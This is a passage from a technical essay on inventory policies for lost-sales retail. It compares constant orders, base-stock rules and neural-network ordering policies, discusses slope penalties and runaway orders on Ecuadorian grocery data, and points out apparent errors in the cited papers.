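The longer the lead time, the less well a shop can predict from today's stock what it will need when the order arrives. Goldberg, Katz-Rogozhnikov and colleagues (2012) prove a related result in *Asymptotic Optimality of Constant-Order Policies for Lost Sales Inventory Models*. If demand is independent from period to period, and the costs and the demand distribution stay fixed, the cost of the best constant order divided by the optimal cost approaches 1 as the lead time grows. They explain that so much random demand occurs between order and delivery that "being smart" brings almost no benefit.

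Constant orders work only because the shop loses sales when it runs out. The order has to be smaller than average demand, or stock would grow without limit. The shop therefore runs out from time to time, but the shortage doesn't accumulate because customers leave. If they waited instead, the backlog would grow forever.

Ordering a constant amount loses many sales. Xin and Goldberg show that, for exponentially distributed demand, the best constant order is average demand times 1 − √(h/(2p + h)), where p is the penalty for a lost sale and h is the cost of holding a unit for one period. If p is nine times h, the shop orders 77% of average demand and turns away the other 23%.

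Goldberg and colleagues cite a result by Reiman for a similar model, where the best constant order beats the best base-stock policy only when the lead time exceeds a critical value. They also cite calculations by Zipkin for a lead time of four periods, in which the constant order never cost more than twice the optimum and cost at most 12% more than the optimum in 38% of the cases.

The guarantees are weaker than these calculations. To bring the constant order within a fraction ε of the optimal cost, the original theorem needs a lead time that grows like 1/ε². The exponential convergence that Xin and Goldberg proved reduces this to log(1/ε). For exponential demand, they calculate the most that the constant order can cost, as a multiple of the optimum:

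| Lost-sale penalty ÷ holding cost | Lead time 4 | Lead time 10 | Lead time 30 | Lead time 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.89 | 1.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 6.77 | 4.43 | 2.45 | 1.15 |
| 99 | 85.21 | 41.77 | 18.20 | 8.49 |

Xie and colleagues use a ratio of nine in their synthetic experiments. At that ratio and a lead time of a week, the guarantee would allow a constant order to cost more than four times the optimum. These are upper limits, and the true gaps are probably much smaller. Base-stock policies also have an advantage when lost sales are expensive, because they become optimal as the penalty grows relative to the holding cost. For a retailer with lead times of five or seven days and a strong dislike of stockouts, base-stock looks like the better starting point, even though it isn't optimal.

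### The wrong form or the wrong level?

Maggiar and colleagues measured what a plain network gains from its extra freedom. They trained it on 40,000 simulated products and tested it on 100,000 others. The network received only the last 32 periods of demand for each product, whereas the classical rules used the product's true demand distribution. The table compares their rewards (average profit per period), and a positive number means the network did better.

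| Problem | Classical rule | Shortest time tested | Longest time tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost sales, lead time 2 to 7 | Base-stock level from the formula for customers who wait | +0.79% | +5.68% |
| Two suppliers, slow lead time 4 to 9 | Two levels, one from a formula and one tuned | −0.35% | +1.68% |
| Perishables, shelf life 2 to 7 | Base-stock level that ignores spoilage | +23.14% | −0.30% |
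| Perishables, shelf life 2 to 7 | Best base-stock level for each product | −0.73% | −0.51% |

The perishables rows are the most informative because both rules have the same form and differ only in the level. At a shelf life of two periods, choosing the right level raised the classical rule's reward by 24%. The network could also vary its order with the age of the stock, but its reward was still slightly lower.

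The tuned rule had an unfair advantage, since the search picked each level using the test products themselves. The network also finished 0.41% behind a rule that knew the demand distribution when goods didn't spoil and there was no lead time, conditions under which base-stock is optimal. Most of its deficit on perishables may therefore come from not knowing demand. These results don't show exactly how much is lost by using the base-stock form for perishables, but the loss is evidently small compared with the loss from a bad level.

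By the same reasoning, the 5.68% gap for lost sales probably overstates how much the form itself worsens performance, because the level came from a formula that assumes customers wait. A level tuned for lost sales would have narrowed the gap.

The two-supplier result is better evidence for flexibility. As the slow supplier's lead time grew, the classical rule's reward fell by 2.3% and the network's by only 0.3%. In the policies that Maggiar and colleagues plotted, the order to the slow supplier became nearly constant, while the order to the fast one still responded to stock. The network learned this pattern, which matches a theorem for long lead times, without being given the theorem.

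### Why a slightly wrong rule can still win

A trained policy can fall short of the best possible one for two reasons. The design may exclude the best policy (*approximation error*), or training on limited data may miss the best policy that the design allows (*estimation error*). Restricting the design tends to increase approximation error and reduce estimation error, so a policy with the wrong form can outperform a more flexible one when data are scarce.

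*VC Theory for Inventory Policies* (Xie, Ma and Xin, 2024) calculates how quickly the second error shrinks for classical rules. It assumes N independent demand histories of T periods each, a fixed lead time and customers who wait when stock runs out, but allows any correlation in demand within a history. For a single base-stock level, the expected error is at most proportional to 1/√N, so four times as many histories halve the bound.

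The argument depends on how many histories a rule can fit at will, meaning that adjusting the rule can produce every combination of low and high costs across them. For any one history, the cost is a convex function of the level, so the levels that keep it below a chosen threshold form a single interval. Three histories give three intervals with at most six endpoints, which divide the line into at most seven pieces. Three histories have eight combinations of low and high costs, and each needs its own piece, so a rule with a single level can fit at most two histories at will, however long they are. The same argument covers base-stock levels and constant orders when sales are lost, because the cost is convex there too.

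For more complicated rules, the number of parameters is a poor guide to the error bound. A policy with a different level in every period has T parameters, one per period, but its error bound is proportional to 1/√N and doesn't grow with T. An (s, S) policy has only two parameters, but its bound grows slowly with T, like √(log T / N). A tiny change in the gap between s and S can move one order to another day and shift every later order. With a separate level for each period and no fixed ordering cost, the inventory position depends only on the last order that raised it and on demand since then, so small changes don't shift all later orders.

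*DeepStock* presents its formulas as consistent with this theory, and Xie, Ma and Xin cite the Alibaba system as a deployment of ideas based on their approach. But the theorems cover only policies restricted to the base-stock or s-and-S form. BASE can undo its own formula, so the bounds don't apply to it. They also don't apply to a network that sets its target from 190 features, even if the network doesn't take the stock level as an input. Any reduction in the data needed at Alibaba must come from how BASE changes training.

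### A target that never sees the stock

Maggiar and colleagues tried the strict design, in which the network outputs a target and doesn't receive the inventory level. They say it improved the learned policy on the simplest problem, which has no lead time, but they give no figures. They still advise against it because theory rarely describes the best policy completely, and they call such a tailored design "fragile". A small change in the problem, such as a new lead time, could make its assumptions false.

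This objection applies to the strict design but mostly not to BASE. If a product starts to spoil, a BASE network can learn to raise its target when much of the stock is old, as long as the stock list shows the age of each unit. The strict network would have to treat old and fresh stock alike until somebody redesigned it.

The strict design has one safety advantage. Its target can't respond to stock, so a surplus can't raise the target and lead to a larger surplus. BASE removes this restriction, so it doesn't have that protection.

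### Penalizing the slope

Instead of changing the output, Maggiar and colleagues keep the plain design and add a structural penalty. It applies to the slopes of the order, which ordinary training software can calculate at little extra cost. For lost sales with a lead time, they use the chain of limits given above. Each condition becomes a number g that is zero or negative when the network obeys the condition:

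- ∂q/∂y(k) ≤ 0, so more stock never raises the order.
- −∂q/∂y(k) − 1 ≤ 0, so one extra unit never lowers the order by more than one.
- ∂q/∂y(i) − ∂q/∂y(j) ≤ 0 whenever i is larger than j, so later deliveries lower the order at least as much as earlier ones.

(The paper prints the first two with the signs reversed, which would penalize the behavior it wants. This looks like a misprint, since its plots show penalized policies moving in the right direction.)

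In each period, training then maximizes

reward − λ · Σ max(0, g)²,

where the sum covers all the conditions and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose one more unit on the shelf raises a network's order by 0.3 units. The first condition gives g = 0.3, so the penalty is 0.09λ. If the order falls by 1.2 units instead, the second condition gives g = 0.2 and a penalty of 0.04λ. At λ = 1,000,000, the value in the experiment below, even a violation of 0.05 costs 2,500, which is more than a typical period's reward in that experiment.

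Plain networks break these conditions mostly in states that training rarely visits. When demand is steady, stock stays within a narrow range, so training does little to correct the network's behavior outside it. Correcting these violations adds little reward while demand stays steady. For lead times of two to seven periods and five values of λ, the penalty changed the average reward by between −0.26% and +0.07%. Large penalties also slowed training somewhat.

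### Runaway orders in an Ecuadorian grocery chain

Maggiar and colleagues tested how the networks handled changing conditions, using weekly sales from 54 stores of Corporación Favorita, an Ecuadorian retailer. They took demand from the sales records but invented the prices and costs. They trained the networks on 26 weeks of 2013 that did not include Christmas, then tested them on 30,000 products from January 2014 onward. The test period included several Christmases and the surge in demand after the April 2016 earthquake.

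They drew 200 training sets for each of five sizes, from 100 to 10,000 products, and trained two networks on each set, one with the penalty and one without. The table gives the paper's mean and median test rewards for the 200 policies at three of those sizes.

| Products in training | Mean, no penalty | Mean, penalty | Median, no penalty | Median, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4.37 × 10⁹ | 2,119.28 | 2,119.28 | 2,133.85 |
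| 1,000 | −734,986.85 | 2,198.36 | 2,198.36 | 2,199.62 |
| 10,000 | 2,232.40 | 2,240.17 | 2,240.17 | 2,240.19 |

The medians differ by less than 1%, so the penalty hardly affected a typical policy. The very large negative means come from policies that performed very badly. In one plotted example, with 1,000 training products, the surge after the earthquake pushed the network out of its usual range. It then bought more as its stock grew, which increased its stock and its purchases further. For one product, the policies with and without the penalty looked much the same between 0 and about 300 units. Above that, the unpenalized network's orders were essentially noise.

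The means don't show how often this happened. A single policy with a reward of about −870 billion could produce the mean for 100 products, even if the other 199 were fine.

The penalized means are also suspect because they match the *unpenalized* medians to the second decimal place in all three rows. Means and medians of different sets of policies would not coincide like this, so somebody probably copied the wrong row into the paper. The true means for penalized policies are therefore unknown.

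Some evidence for the penalty is unaffected by the error. A histogram for 1,000 training products shows that rewards were more tightly grouped with the penalty and fewer were poor. But the histogram cuts off at a reward of 2,000, so it can't show how bad the worst penalized policies were. The experiment shows that plain networks can run away after a shock and suggests that the penalty makes this rarer.

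### Could BASE run away too?

BASE can produce runaway orders even though it subtracts the whole inventory position before ordering, because the target can rise faster than the position.

Suppose a shop sells 20 units per period and its network has learned the target

μ(p) = max(100, 1.2p − 20),

where p is the position before ordering. Up to a position of 100, the target stays at 100 and the network follows a perfect base-stock policy. In normal operation, the position moves between 80 and 100, so training may never reveal anything wrong. Now suppose a canceled promotion leaves the shop with a position of 250:

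| Period | Position before ordering | Target | Order | Position after selling 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 280 | 30 | 260 |
| 2 | 260 | 292 | 32 | 272 |
| 3 | 272 | 306.4 | 34.4 | 286.4 |

After 30 periods, the position is about 12,000. In general, let the target be a + cp and demand d per period. As long as orders are positive, the next position is p′ = a + cp − d. If c is greater than 1, the position p\* = (d − a)/(c − 1) stays constant, and subtracting it from both sides gives

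p′ − p\* = c(p − p\*).

Any excess over p\* is multiplied by c in every period. In the example, p\* is 200 and the excess grows from 50 to 60, 72 and 86.4. A shop that starts at 150 is below p\*, so its position falls back to the normal range.

If c is between 0 and 1, the same equation implies that the excess shrinks. A constant order has c = 1, so "always order 30" satisfies every condition in the structural penalty, even though a shop that sells 20 would keep accumulating unsold stock. In practice, the ordinary costs used in training should prevent this. If a network's orders match demand in its usual range and never rise with stock, it can't order more than demand when it has a surplus.

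BASE probably makes runaway orders less likely, though it can't exclude them. If the output levels off outside the network's training range, a plain network keeps placing the same order, while a BASE network keeps the same target and orders nothing until the surplus has sold. A BASE network would run away at a position of 250 only if its target were above 270 and kept rising with the stock. Neither paper tests this. Xie and colleagues compare their formulas with the plain design but not with a penalty, and Maggiar and colleagues compare penalized and unpenalized plain networks on the grocery data.

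A penalty on slopes could also miss the fault in the example, because it applies only to states that training visits, and between 80 and 100 the network obeys every condition. Training with a wider range of starting stocks would expose the problem. Maggiar and colleagues started training with up to 20 times average demand in stock, though their aim was to let a network learn to return surplus goods. A cap on the target is simpler and works even in states that training never reached. With a cap of 150, the shop in the example would order nothing until its position fell below 150.

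### Building the slope into the network

*Monotone networks* fix the direction of a slope everywhere, including in states that never occur in training. In a simple version, the designer fixes the signs of the weights that connect the stock to the output, so that more stock can only reduce the amount ordered. The other inputs remain unrestricted.

Maggiar and colleagues discuss monotone networks but don't test them. They object that the necessary constraints either limit what the network can express or make it hard to train. They also point out that a monotone network enforces only the direction of the response. It doesn't ensure that an extra unit of stock lowers the order by at most one unit, or that later deliveries affect the order more than earlier ones.

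Changing the network's inputs would solve the last problem. Instead of separate stock figures, the network could receive running totals: the most recent order, the two most recent orders together, and so on up to the whole inventory position. A unit in the most recent order counts towards every total, while a unit on the shelf counts only towards the last. If the network's new order can only fall as each total rises, a unit in the most recent order lowers it at least as much as a unit on the shelf does.

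Combining a monotone network with BASE has limited benefits. If the target can only rise with stock, c is at least 0, so an extra unit of stock never lowers the order by more than one unit. The plain monotone network lacks this limit, but the combination still allows c = 1.2 and runaway orders. If the target can only fall with stock, runaway orders are impossible, but c can't be above 0. The sandwich shop needs c = 0.4, so it would have to count its old sandwiches as if they were fresh.
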